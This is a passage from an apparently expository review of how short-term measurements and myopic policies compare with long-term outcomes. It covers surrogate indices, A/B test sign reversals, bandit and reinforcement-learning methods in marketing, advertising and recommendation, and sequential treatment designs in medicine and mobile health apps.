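After six quarters of data, the naive estimate is nearly twice the true effect, because the Riverside program urged people to take any job they could find and its large initial effect faded. The index corrects for this by using old records to measure how well early employment predicts employment years later. But it needs enough early data. After one quarter, its estimate was only about a sixth of the true effect.

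The test was a little easier than a real forecast because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that served as surrogates. Also, nobody in 1990 would have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in past studies, so that later researchers have some basis for choosing their own.

They also checked the assumptions against the hidden data. With six quarters of measurements, surrogacy looked plausible, because the program had almost no remaining effect among people with the same early records. Comparability failed, because the employment rate over the nine years was about 1 percentage point lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early records. The estimate may have stayed accurate despite this because a gap that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out in the comparison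 between them.

The estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data would show only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points. Without comparability, the range would be −7.6 to +19.4.

### Discounts for newspaper subscribers

Estimating an average effect is easier than deciding what to do for each person. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, used a surrogate index to choose which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. They show that the index's estimate of an effect can be the wrong size and still lead to the best decision, as long as the sign is right for every kind of subscriber.

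In August 2018 they gave 806 of about 45,000 subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. They chose these subscribers at random, but gave people who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of selection. The surrogates were each subscriber's payments and reading in the website's 20 most visited sections over the next six months. They used records from 2015 to 2018 to link these surrogates to three-year revenue. The resulting policy gave the discount to 21% of subscribers, with a predicted gain of $40 per subscriber over three years compared with giving no discounts (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

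After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could check the method against actual revenue. They trained one policy on an index that predicted 18-month revenue from the first six months, and another on the actual 18-month revenue. The index-based policy earned $8 less per subscriber than the other, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the experiment rules out a large loss but not a moderate one. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

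In the experiment, policies trained simply to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering no discounts. A discount costs up to $15.52 in the first eight weeks, while the benefit comes from people who stay longer. An index based on only the first month also failed, probably because nobody had seen the price go back up by then.

A second experiment in 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers, tested six offers. The policy learned from it sent a quarter of subscribers only a thank-you email and gave about half of them one of the two smallest discounts. It almost never chose a bigger discount or the $20 gift card. Yang and colleagues put the total gain from the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but this is a projection from the index, not money already received.

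### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Maystre and colleagues worked on podcast recommendations at the audio service Spotify. The existing system showed each user the podcast they were most likely to play straight away. The new one chose from the same list but scored each podcast by

[P(listen | recommended) − P(listen | not recommended)] × [1 + γ(V_listen − V_no listen)]

The first bracket is the extra chance that the user listens today because of the recommendation. The second is the value of that listen, which is 1 for today plus the discounted increase in the number of later days the user will play the same podcast. A "stickiness" model predicts those later days from the user's tastes and how often and how recently they have played the podcast.

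Suppose 10% of users try podcast A when it is recommended, 6% try podcast B when it is recommended, and nobody finds either one otherwise. Trying A leads to an average of 2 more days of listening (after discounting), and trying B leads to 9. Counting the first day, A scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and B scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the new system recommends B while the old one recommends A.

In a randomised test, the new system increased the time affected users spent listening to recommended podcasts by 81% over 60 days. Because Spotify measured this listening directly, the result doesn't depend on the surrogate being valid. A larger test also found an increase in overall podcast listening, which suggests that the recommended podcasts didn't just replace other podcasts.

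The system relies on a version of surrogacy. It assumes that a podcast someone finds through a recommendation is as habit-forming as one they find by searching, and it ignores any effect a recommendation has on listening to other podcasts. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating the effect of one recommendation on months of app use to estimating the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. By looking only at later listening to the same podcast, they cut the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 in illustrative offline experiments. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), also from Spotify, instead updates its estimate of a podcast's long-term appeal as data on each user's listening arrives.

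### How often the early sign is right

Planning for the long run helped in all these cases, but judging how common they are requires looking at ordinary product changes too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, though their sizes often differ. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, which is the short-run effect on the same metric the company cares about in the long run.

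In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that only 79% of the changes that a two-week surrogate index would have launched also showed a significant gain at two months. The index found only 65% of all the changes with a significant gain at that point.

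These figures are consistent if about one change in ten showed a significant gain at two months. Out of 100 changes, the index would then miss about 3.5 of the 10 good ones and wrongly launch about 1.7 others, so it would agree with the two-month result 95% of the time. Never launching anything would agree 90% of the time. Short tests may still be the better choice, because each takes a quarter of the time and a company that ran about 53% more of them would find as many good changes.

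According to Sigerson and colleagues, sign reversals are most common in three areas: changes to the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. They give several examples of the first kind:

- Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
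- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months.
- Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

The experts thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers. However, companies rarely run long experiments, and they stop those with bad early results, so few records exist of changes that started badly and ended well.

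Even if reversals are rare among ordinary changes, they may be common among the actions a program chooses, because the action with the highest prediction is more likely to be one whose value was overestimated. One workshop participant described a similar problem with human designers. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this may not increase activity on day 60.

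Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. But to estimate the weights without further assumptions, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the index. Chance can also create a false link. If one group happens to contain keener users, both its early and late figures will be high, even when the change being tested does nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other. Researchers are still studying how to estimate long-term effects from a large store of past experiments, as in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026).

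### Choosing among fast-trained policies with slow feedback

A team that can observe some late outcomes, but too few to train a whole policy, can use the method in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025). The method trains a small family of policies on plentiful fast feedback, then uses the scarce slow feedback to choose among them for each user.

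They build the family of policies in two ways. One is to train a single policy on fast feedback and then adjust it, for example by moving suspected clickbait down the ranking by different amounts. The other is to train policies on different rewards, such as different weights on clicks, likes and purchases. The slow level then treats each policy as one action and learns which policy to give each kind of user.

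The news site could do this by training one ranking policy with a clickbait penalty and one without. Both policies would learn from millions of clicks which stories interest which readers. The site would then need renewal data only to choose between the two. If the renewal rates were 60% and 54%, about 1,000 subscribers on each policy would normally be enough to detect the difference. This choice requires no surrogacy assumption, because the site observes renewals directly.

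Rastogi and colleagues calculated that when 49 of 50 unknown parameters can be learned from fast feedback, the method needs about 98% fewer slow observations than learning all 50 from slow feedback. They then tested the method in three simulations.

The first experiment simulated five-turn conversations between a language model and a user, either a child wanting to avoid harmful content or an expert wanting accurate answers. A second language model played the user and rated each reply. A third, larger model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. The family contained two versions of the assistant, one trained mainly to be harmless and one mainly to be helpful. Choosing between them for each user, based on the final judgement, gave the most satisfying conversations. Optimising each reply separately did worse, because some replies that seemed acceptable on their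 own spoiled the whole conversation. With only two kinds of user and two versions of the assistant, though, the slow level had very little to learn.

The second simulation was a food recommender with 1,500 users for training and 300 for testing. The fast level chose one of ten cuisines, with relevance as its reward. The slow level chose how random the language model's wording should be, because some users returned more often when suggestions were varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the return score was 0.86 with a setting chosen for each user, 0.77 with the best single setting for everyone, and 0.48 with no randomness, the setting that gave the most relevant replies. When the information about users was much noisier, the first two scores fell to 0.62 and 0.52. Rastogi and colleagues added a third level for users whose long-term satisfaction stopped rising once they visited often enough. The three-level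 version did best on this longest-term measure, with little loss on the other measures.

The third simulation used real users and videos from KuaiRand, a video app dataset, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. The slow level chose which group of videos to promote for each user. This kept the simulated return rate high with two to five groups, though it lost some clicks. A policy trained only on clicks had low return rates throughout.

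In all three simulations, the researchers or a language model supplied the long-term outcomes, so the method still needs a test with real users. The method can choose only from the policies in the family. If a tutoring company trained ten policies that all gave novices the answer, the method could not select one that offered a hint, even with perfect data on final exam results.

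## What do direct comparisons in marketing, advertising and recommendation show?

Companies usually send catalogues, adverts and coupons to the same people many times, and each one can change how a person responds to the next, which a one-step model ignores. Researchers have compared such models with far-sighted methods in several areas of marketing, but mostly in simulators, where the results depend on assumptions about how people respond. Of the new results below, only the catalogue test and the experiments on the amount of advertising involved real people.

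### Mailing catalogues

Catalogue firms typically estimated each customer's chance of ordering, then mailed to everyone whose expected order covered the cost, according to *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006). This left out people who were unlikely to order now but would become more likely to order later if they kept receiving catalogues. Rhenania, a German catalogue company, found through a long series of tests that mailing to such people could be profitable. Simester and colleagues also cite an early comparison on public direct-mail data, in which a policy trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than a myopic one.

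They developed their own method with a women's clothing catalogue that had records of 1.73 million customers. Thirteen numbers described each customer's past orders, the catalogues they had received and the season. The researchers divided active customers, who had bought something in the past three years, into 500 states. For each state they calculated the average profit after mailing and after not mailing, and how often customers then moved to each of the other states. They then used policy iteration on these figures to decide whether to mail customers in each state.

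The predicted benefit depended heavily on how much weight the firm gave to future profits. A profit one year away counts for about 19% of its full value at a monthly interest rate of 15%, and about 90% at a monthly rate of 0.87%.

| Monthly interest rate | Value per customer, current policy | Value per customer, new policy | Predicted gain | Share of customers mailed by the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
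| 15% | $11.14 | $11.88 | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | $17.58 | $18.82 | 7% | 43% |
| 5% | $35.13 | $40.40 | 15% | 64% |
| 3% | $55.25 | $71.16 | 29% | 73% |
| 0.87% | $140.45 | $248.81 | 77% | 76% |

The firm's current policy mailed to 59% of active customers. At high interest rates, the new policy was only slightly better than the current one, probably because the firm already had plenty of feedback on immediate orders.

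These values come from customers whose data was not used to choose the policy. When measured on the same data used to choose it, a policy based on 100,000 customers looked better than one based on 1.6 million ($275 against $260 at the lowest rate). On the separate customers, the policy based on the smaller sample was worse ($235 against $249). Optimisation favours chance overestimates, and a smaller sample contains more of them.

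The firm then tested the method on 60,000 randomly selected active customers for six months, during which it sent 12 catalogues. It randomly assigned customers to the new policy or the current one. The new policy used a 3% monthly interest rate and, because time was short, the smaller sample. The table compares the new policy with the current one and gives the predicted differences in brackets.

| Customer's value at the start | Profit during the test | Estimated future value at the end | Total |
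|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −96% (−56%) | +27% (+22%) | +7% (+11%) |
| Moderate | 0% (−2%) | +14% (+7%) | +10% (+5%) |
| High | −26% (0%) | −15% (+5%) | −16% (+3%) |

For low-value customers, the new policy mailed more often and gave up nearly all of the six months' profit. Judging whether this paid off depends on an estimate of future value from the same model that recommended the mailings. Simester and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on later profits. The result for moderate-value customers is more convincing, because the firm lost nothing during the test.

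The policy failed with the most valuable customers. It mailed to them less often than the firm normally did, and lost more in sales than it saved in postage and printing. The old records contained little evidence about what happened when these customers were not mailed, since the firm had mailed to them more than 85% of the time. Almost all the exceptions fell on nine of the 108 mailing dates. The policy showed some sign of recovery by the end, when it sent 20% fewer catalogues over four weeks and earned 2% more gross profit before mailing costs. After seeing the results, the firm was keen to use the new method for its less valuable customers but preferred to keep its existing policy for the most valuable ones.

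### A misleading way to score a policy

Live tests are slow, so researchers often try to judge a new policy from old records. A popular dataset for this comes from the 1998 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. It covers 95,412 people who had donated to a charity for US veterans with spinal cord injuries or disease but had then given nothing for at least a year. The records span 23 periods and distinguish 12 actions (11 kinds of mailing, plus no mailing).

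Tkachenko (2015), in *Autonomous CRM Control via CLV Approximation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on these records by Q-learning, which adjusts the estimate of Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Tkachenko scored the resulting policy by comparing average donations, which were $4.90 when the charity had taken the recommended action and $1.60 when it had not.

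*Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) calls this evaluation "fundamentally flawed" because it counts only immediate donations, although the policy is supposed to increase donations over the long run, and because the two groups may contain different kinds of donors.

To see the second problem, suppose half the donors give $10 whatever they receive and the other half never give. A model could learn to recommend the charity's own choice of mailing for the donors who give and a different mailing for the rest. The records where the charity's choice matched the model's recommendation would then show an average donation of $10, and the others $0. The model would appear to double the charity's average of $5, even though the choice of mailing has no effect on donations.

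Timing can produce the same illusion. According to Li and colleagues, the charity seems to have sent the same mailing to every donor in a given period. A policy that always chose one kind of mailing would therefore be scored only on the periods when the charity sent that mailing. If one of those periods fell just before Christmas, the policy might look good for that reason alone.

If the charity had chosen every mailing at random, with equal chances, the records that agree with the policy's choices would be a fair sample. Their average would be a valid estimate of the policy's immediate reward, but it would still leave out the effect on later donations.

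### Memory and foresight in charity mailings

Li and colleagues instead used the records to build a simulator in which a policy could choose every mailing itself. Five numbers describe each donor: how recently and how often they have given, their average donation, and how many mailings they have received in the past six months and overall. After each action, the simulator draws new values for these numbers from probability tables estimated from the records. A recurrent network generates the donation from the donor's whole history, so two donors with the same five numbers can respond differently.

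In the main experiment, the models learned from about 100,000 simulated steps. The mailings in this data were chosen at random, in the same proportions as in the charity's records. One group of models predicted the immediate donation and chose the mailing with the highest predicted donation. The other group used Q-learning with γ = 0.9. The table shows the average donation per step under the resulting policies.

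| What the model predicts | Without a recurrent network | With a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate donation | $8.10 | $9.03 |
| Long-run value | $9.14 | $9.39 |

Without recurrent networks, the far-sighted Q-learning policy earned $1.04 more per step than the one-step policy. Adding a recurrent network to the one-step model gave it a memory and raised its earnings by $0.93 per step, closing about 90% of the gap even though it still predicted only the next reward. When both models had a memory, Q-learning earned only $0.36, or 4%, more per step. Even the $1.04 gap may partly reflect memory, because the simpler Q-learning model could use up to three recent observations while the simpler one-step model used only the current one.

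A hybrid of the two approaches scored highest, at $9.66. A recurrent network learns to predict the next donation and the donor's next five numbers, so it must keep a useful summary of the past, which Q-learning uses as its state. The hybrid reached $9.66 when both parts were trained together, and $9.49 when the predictor was trained first and the Q-learning part afterwards.

The one-step models may have had a disadvantage because their target was not quite the expected immediate donation. The main text describes the target as whether the donor gives anything, but the mailing that persuades the most people to give may not raise the most money. The appendix instead describes a regression on the size of donations above zero.

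It is also unclear how well the simulator represents real donors. In the simulator, even the weakest of these policies earned more than four times the $1.80 per step that Tkachenko found in the actual records. The charity may have been using its mailings very badly, or the policies may have exploited errors in the simulator, and only a live test could show which.

When Li and colleagues trained the models on the mailings that the charity had actually sent, with the simulator supplying only the donations, every model did worse and the reinforcement learning models fell below the one-step models. Every donor had received the same mailing in each period, so the data contained almost no evidence about the alternatives, and such gaps harm long-run estimates more than one-step estimates. With varied mailings, the reinforcement learning models stayed ahead across datasets from 50,000 to 500,000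 steps. A company with data like the charity's would therefore do better to vary its mailings before it tries to maximise long-term value.

### Too many adverts

Websites also show adverts to the same people repeatedly, but the systems that choose the adverts often ignore this. In *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh point out that ordinary click prediction treats two visits by one person as visits by two different people. It therefore optimises only one step ahead.

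Whether people look at adverts at all can change between visits. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this on Google's search results page, using the terms "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness" for long-term changes in how willing users are to interact with adverts. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, a conference paper on the same research, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn that the effect measured during an experiment does not always predict the final effect once users have adapted.

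A blog post about the paper, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains Google's finding that showing more adverts raises revenue at first but requires the company to use weaker ones. Over time, people look at and click on adverts less, and are less likely to keep using the service. In long experiments, showing fewer adverts reduced revenue at first but increased it later. The post reports that Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% as a result.

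A short test can favour a change that lowers revenue in the long run. Suppose extra adverts immediately raise revenue per search by 5%, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click. Revenue per search ends up at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its original level, a loss of 3.4%. A test that stopped before users began to adapt would show only the 5% gain.

Google's experiments show that maximising immediate revenue can reduce long-term revenue on a real service. They compared different amounts of advertising, so they don't show whether a reinforcement learning system would have found the better level by itself. LinkedIn faces a similar tradeoff in its news feed, where adverts compete with updates from a member's network. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes over time.

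For recommendations, the Spotify podcast test described earlier is a more direct live comparison of short-sighted and far-sighted choices.

### Coupons in a simulated shop

Maximising long-term value doesn't always produce a better policy, even when today's action affects later sales. Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions*, simulated a shop with 2,514 products. At each step, a program sets the size of each customer's discount coupon. The customer then decides whether to visit, which product categories and products to buy, and how many of each product. Past visits and browsing affect the chance of another visit, so a coupon can have a delayed benefit.

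When every customer received the same offer, giving no discount produced the most revenue, but discounts of up to 50% kept more customers. Matching the coupon to each customer might therefore work better than any single offer.

The programs learned from 100,000 customers who received random coupons for 50 steps, equivalent to about a year. Xia and colleagues then measured revenue over the next 20 steps, relative to continuing with random coupons. The bandit methods maximised immediate revenue, and the reinforcement learning methods maximised the discounted total.

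| Method | Revenue (random = 1) | Average coupon discount (random = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No coupons | 1.12 | none |
| Linear bandits (two versions) | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| Neural network bandit | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| DQN (reinforcement learning) | 0.96 | 1.71 |

The best short-sighted and far-sighted methods tied, and performance varied widely within each group. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, kept the most customers but gave such generous discounts that it earned less than assigning coupons at random. Xia and colleagues suggest that the linear bandits did well because the rewards in this shop have a simple structure. Most customers buy only a few of the available products, so the more flexible neural networks can easily fit a pattern to chance purchases.

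PPO has a small advantage in the table because it reached the same revenue with smaller discounts. But it needed more data. With a tenth as many customers, its revenue fell by about 7%, compared with about 1% for the linear bandits.

The benchmark probably understates the value of looking ahead. The researchers raised the average chance of visiting the shop to about 90%, which leaves little room for a coupon to bring back a lost customer. The evaluation covers only about five months. The researchers also capped the discount factor at 0.9 during tuning, and the tuned value for PPO was 0.82, which gives an effective horizon of between five and six steps.

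### Bidding for adverts

The delayed harm is much stronger in the simulator from *DynamAuction* (Patard, Pla and colleagues, 2026). An advertiser bids in a series of auctions, about 48 on average, to show adverts to one person. The highest bidder wins each auction but pays the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this kind, the best bid is what the advert is worth to the bidder.

Here, showing adverts too close together makes the person less likely to buy for the rest of the campaign. A gap of d units of time between two adverts multiplies the chance that a later advert leads to a purchase by 1 − 0.9e^(−d). A gap of one unit therefore cuts the chance by a third, while a gap of three units cuts it by only about 4%. A myopic advertiser bids the full value of the current advert, so it wins too often and makes later adverts less effective.

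Patard and colleagues compared several ways of bidding:

- Two myopic methods bid the value of the current advert. One knows the exact value and the other estimates it by simulation.
- Shading multiplies the estimated value by a constant. The best constant turned out to be 0.4.
- Model-predictive control (MPC) considers ten possible bids before each auction. It simulates many possible futures after each bid, chooses the bid with the highest average profit, and repeats the process at the next auction.
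- PPO learns a bidding policy by trial and error, with a discount factor of 0.99.

In the main version, purchases happen an average of one time unit after the advert, and the program gets no information about which advert caused them. The second version removes this delay but keeps the lasting harm from showing adverts too often. The scores are the average profit per campaign.

| Method | Delayed purchases | Immediate purchases |
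|---|---|---|
| MPC, looking 25 time units ahead | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| PPO, average of three training runs | 2.97 | 4.07 |
| Shading | 3.68 | 3.82 |
| Myopic, exact value | 2.82 | 2.96 |
| Myopic, estimated value | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Same bid every time | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The myopic methods earned about a third less than MPC whether rewards were delayed or immediate, because even an immediate reward leaves out the harm to later adverts. PPO earned much less than shading with delayed rewards but slightly more with immediate ones. Delayed rewards therefore make it harder to learn which action earned a reward, but the myopic choice is wrong because actions have delayed effects on the state.

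With 60 simulations per bid, MPC's score rose from 3.94 with a planning horizon of 10 time units to 4.11 with 25 and 4.21 with 35. The best version, which also assumed that later bids would be more cautious, scored 4.33.

Methods that learned by trial and error sometimes did badly even with a long horizon. In the main version, two PPO runs scored about 3.5, but a third with identical settings scored 1.84. PPO did worse when given five times as much training. Two other deep reinforcement learning methods, TD3 and SAC, averaged 2.01 and 0.71, both below the myopic methods. One of the three TD3 runs learned never to bid. SAC won many cheap auctions and kept its audience worn out.

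MPC also had a large advantage that a real advertiser would not have, because it planned with the simulator's own rules. It had to learn only the value of the current advert, but when it learned that from 10 campaigns instead of 1,000, its score fell to 2.18, below those of the myopic methods. The best version took about 2.3 seconds per bid on a laptop, which is too slow for auctions that take place while a web page loads.

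Shading is much easier to use, since it needs only a myopic prediction and one constant. Patard and colleagues chose the constant using the same campaigns on which they reported results, which slightly favours shading. They also studied two simpler problems in which they could calculate the best policy. In one, each additional advert was less effective than the last, and in the other, an advert was less effective if it came soon after the previous one. In both, the best bid was a fairly steady fraction of the myopic value, mostly between 0.4 and 0.65. The difference between shading and the best policy was within the noise, while bidding the full myopic value lost 14% in the first problem and 10% in the second.

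PPO did no better than the exact myopic method in the second problem at first, scoring 7.05 against 7.10. It received the current time and the time of the last advert as separate inputs, but its bids hardly changed with the difference between them. When the researchers supplied the time since the last advert directly, PPO's score rose to 7.64, close to the optimum of 7.88. As in the charity simulator, a better description of the state improved the decisions without any change to the horizon.

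## Where do delayed effects matter in medicine, teaching, lending and transport?

Doctors, teachers, lenders and taxi dispatchers also make decisions that change what they can achieve later. The delays range from minutes to years, and finding out whether looking ahead helps is much easier in some of these fields than in others.

### Choosing a first treatment

Doctors often treat long-term conditions such as depression and alcohol dependence in stages. They start one treatment, watch the patient for a few weeks, and then continue it, add another or switch. The action is the treatment, the immediate reward is the early response, and the delayed effect is the change in how well the next treatment works.

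Suppose treatment A helps 60% of patients within two months and treatment B helps 50%. A doctor who considers only early response would start with A. But suppose A's side effects make other treatments hard to tolerate, so the best follow-up helps only 10% of the patients for whom A failed, while the best follow-up to B helps 50% of those for whom B failed. Starting with A then helps 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of patients in the end, and starting with B helps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

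Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, finds the best plan by working backwards. (Such plans are also known as dynamic treatment regimes.) Let h be everything the doctor knows when choosing the second treatment b, and let Y be the final outcome. The value of reaching that point is

V₂(h) = max over b of E[Y | h, b]

The best first treatment is the one that leads to the highest average V₂. This is the Bellman equation for two decisions, with the whole reward at the end.

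Murphy shows that comparing first treatments in one trial and follow-ups in another can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first trial gives everyone who doesn't respond a standard follow-up that helps 10% of them, whichever treatment they had before. A would then have the higher success rate, 64% against 55%, even though B is the better start when the right follow-up is available.

The best follow-up can depend on the first treatment. In Murphy's main example, people who recover from alcohol dependence through behavioural therapy have learned to use counselling, so they may benefit from more of it by telephone. People who recovered on medication may do just as well with cheaper monitoring. According to presentation slides hosted by ISCTM, a society for research on clinical trial methods, a first treatment can also bring out symptoms that help the doctor choose the next one.

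A less obvious reason is that each treatment fails for different people. Murphy imagines that half of all patients have a highly structured life and half a chaotic one, and that the doctor can't observe which. Medication fails for 30% of each group. Therapy fails for 10% of the structured group and 50% of the chaotic group, which is also 30% overall. After a failure, structured patients go without alcohol on 30% of days if the doctor intensifies treatment and 20% if the doctor switches it. For chaotic patients, the figures are 10% with intensifying and 15% with switching.

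| First treatment that failed | Days without alcohol after switching | Days without alcohol after intensifying |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 17.5% | 20% |
| Therapy | 15.8% | 13.3% |

The doctor should intensify treatment after medication fails but switch treatments after therapy fails, because most people whose therapy fails have chaotic lives. The doctor can't tell this from the early response rates, which are identical for the two treatments.

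Murphy recommends learning such plans from data collected in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, which randomises patients again at each treatment decision. Researchers then see the outcome of every sequence of treatments.

*Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of this kind in children aged 5 to 12 with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Of the 146 children who completed it, 74 started with a low dose of a stimulant and 72 with behavioural treatment (eight group sessions for parents and a daily report card at school). After eight weeks, or later if problems returned, the researchers randomly assigned children who needed more help either to a stronger version of their first treatment or to have the other treatment added.

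By the end of the school year, the children who started with behavioural treatment broke significantly fewer classroom rules. Adding medication to behavioural treatment also worked better than the reverse, even though both groups ended up with both treatments. One possible reason is that parents attended far more of the training when it came first. The review *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reports that starting with behavioural treatment also cost less.

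The trial is good evidence that the order of treatments matters. It was designed to compare results at the end of the year, so it does not directly test how often the best early response would mislead a doctor.

### Prompts that people stop noticing

HeartSteps, a health app that encourages walking, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. The immediate reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. The delayed effect is that users tire of suggestions and respond less to later ones.

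In the first HeartSteps trial, 37 inactive adults received suggestions at random for six weeks. Walking suggestions raised the step count at first, but *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports no detectable effect by day 29. A program that maximises steps over the next half-hour would tend to send too many suggestions, because each one looks harmless by itself.

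Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, tried to correct this for the next version without learning a full model of each user. Their program keeps a running "dosage" x of recent messages. At each decision time it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received a message since the last one. Without new messages, the dosage halves in a little under three days. The program sends a suggestion only if

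immediate benefit > γ[H(x, don't send) − H(x, send)]

where H is the expected discounted reward from the next decision onwards. This is the earlier condition for an action to be worth its delayed cost. The program is unsure of the benefit, so it sends the suggestion with the probability that the inequality holds, kept between 10% and 80% so that it goes on learning.

To estimate H from little data, Liao and colleagues assume that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, and that weather, location and everything else vary independently of past suggestions. The long-run part of the problem then requires tracking essentially one number, the dosage.

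They tested the program on simulated users based on the 37 people in the first trial. It earned more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. When they tuned the discount factor in simulation, they considered values from 0 to 0.95 and chose 0.9 every time. But the bandit also lacked a correction for errors in predicting how much people walk without a suggestion, so some of the gain may have come from that correction rather than from the delayed-effect term.

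A pilot with eight real users showed that the program could be slow to cut back on suggestions that weren't working. One user walked much more after suggestions at first but began to respond less around 10 July, and the program didn't cut back much until about 16 July. Another user didn't respond at all, yet still had a 20–40% chance of getting a suggestion each time. On average the eight users took 125 more steps per half-hour than in their first week, but there was no control group. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a later HeartSteps trial with 91 users that still used 30-minute step counts as the reward. Gazi and colleagues note that the users, technology and messages have changed over four deployments, which makes it hard to reuse old data.

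### A penalty set by hand

Oralytics, the toothbrushing project mentioned earlier, has an even simpler remedy. Its bandit algorithm decides twice a day whether to send a prompt before brushing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, subtract a penalty from the reward when a prompt is likely to do harm later:

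reward = brushing quality − penalty

Brushing quality is the number of seconds of brushing, up to 180, not counting time spent pressing too hard. The penalty applies only when the program sends a prompt, and it has two parts:

- 100 points if the user has brushed well over the past week (an average above 111) and has received prompts more than about half the time.
- 100 points if the user has received prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush.

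Suppose a prompt would add 20 seconds of brushing today. If the user already brushes well and has received 60% of possible prompts, the algorithm counts that prompt as a loss of 80. The algorithm still maximises only the next reward, but that reward now includes a rough estimate of the prompt's later harm. HeartSteps estimates this harm from data, while the Oralytics team used expert judgement to set the thresholds for the penalty and simulations to set its size.

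In those simulations, brushing was worst without a penalty in every version, both on average and for the people who brushed least. However, the simulated users became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the penalty, so the designers' assumption about when prompts become annoying was built into the test. The earlier brushing records also contained no prompts, so the researchers had to make up plausible effects for them. Trella and colleagues regarded the value of 100 as provisional.

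Oralytics then ran in a clinical trial from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from 72 of the 79 participants, each of whom had 140 decision times. The program learned that an evening prompt helped people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did not help people who brushed for about 100 seconds, had received prompts nearly half the time and had used the app.

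The researchers checked whether these patterns were due to chance by rerunning the algorithm 500 times on simulated users for whom prompts made no difference. The two patterns passed this check, but a third, which had looked just as convincing, did not. The trial shows that the method can learn something useful from scarce data. However, the trial had no comparison group with an unpenalised reward, so we can't tell how much the penalty helped.

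### Separate paths for benefit and burden

More recently, researchers have tried to model why a prompt has delayed effects. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a program for a trial in which about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will receive activity suggestions over 36 weeks. The goal is for patients to enjoy being active, which makes them more likely to keep it up. The program makes 12 decisions a week, but its main reward comes from a single weekly survey.

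Liu, Cho and colleagues drew a causal diagram with two paths from a suggestion to later enjoyment:

- *Benefit:* a suggestion affects how the person expects to feel and how much they walk, which affects their enjoyment the following week.
- *Burden:* a suggestion affects whether the person uses the app, wears the activity tracker and answers surveys. This changes how useful they find the app the following week, and their enjoyment the week after that.

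The burden therefore arrives a week after the benefit. Suppose a suggestion raises next week's score by 0.10 and lowers the following week's by 0.15. With a weekly discount factor of 0.5, its value is 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025, so the program sends it. With a factor of 0.9, its value is 0.10 − 0.135 = −0.035, so the program doesn't send it.

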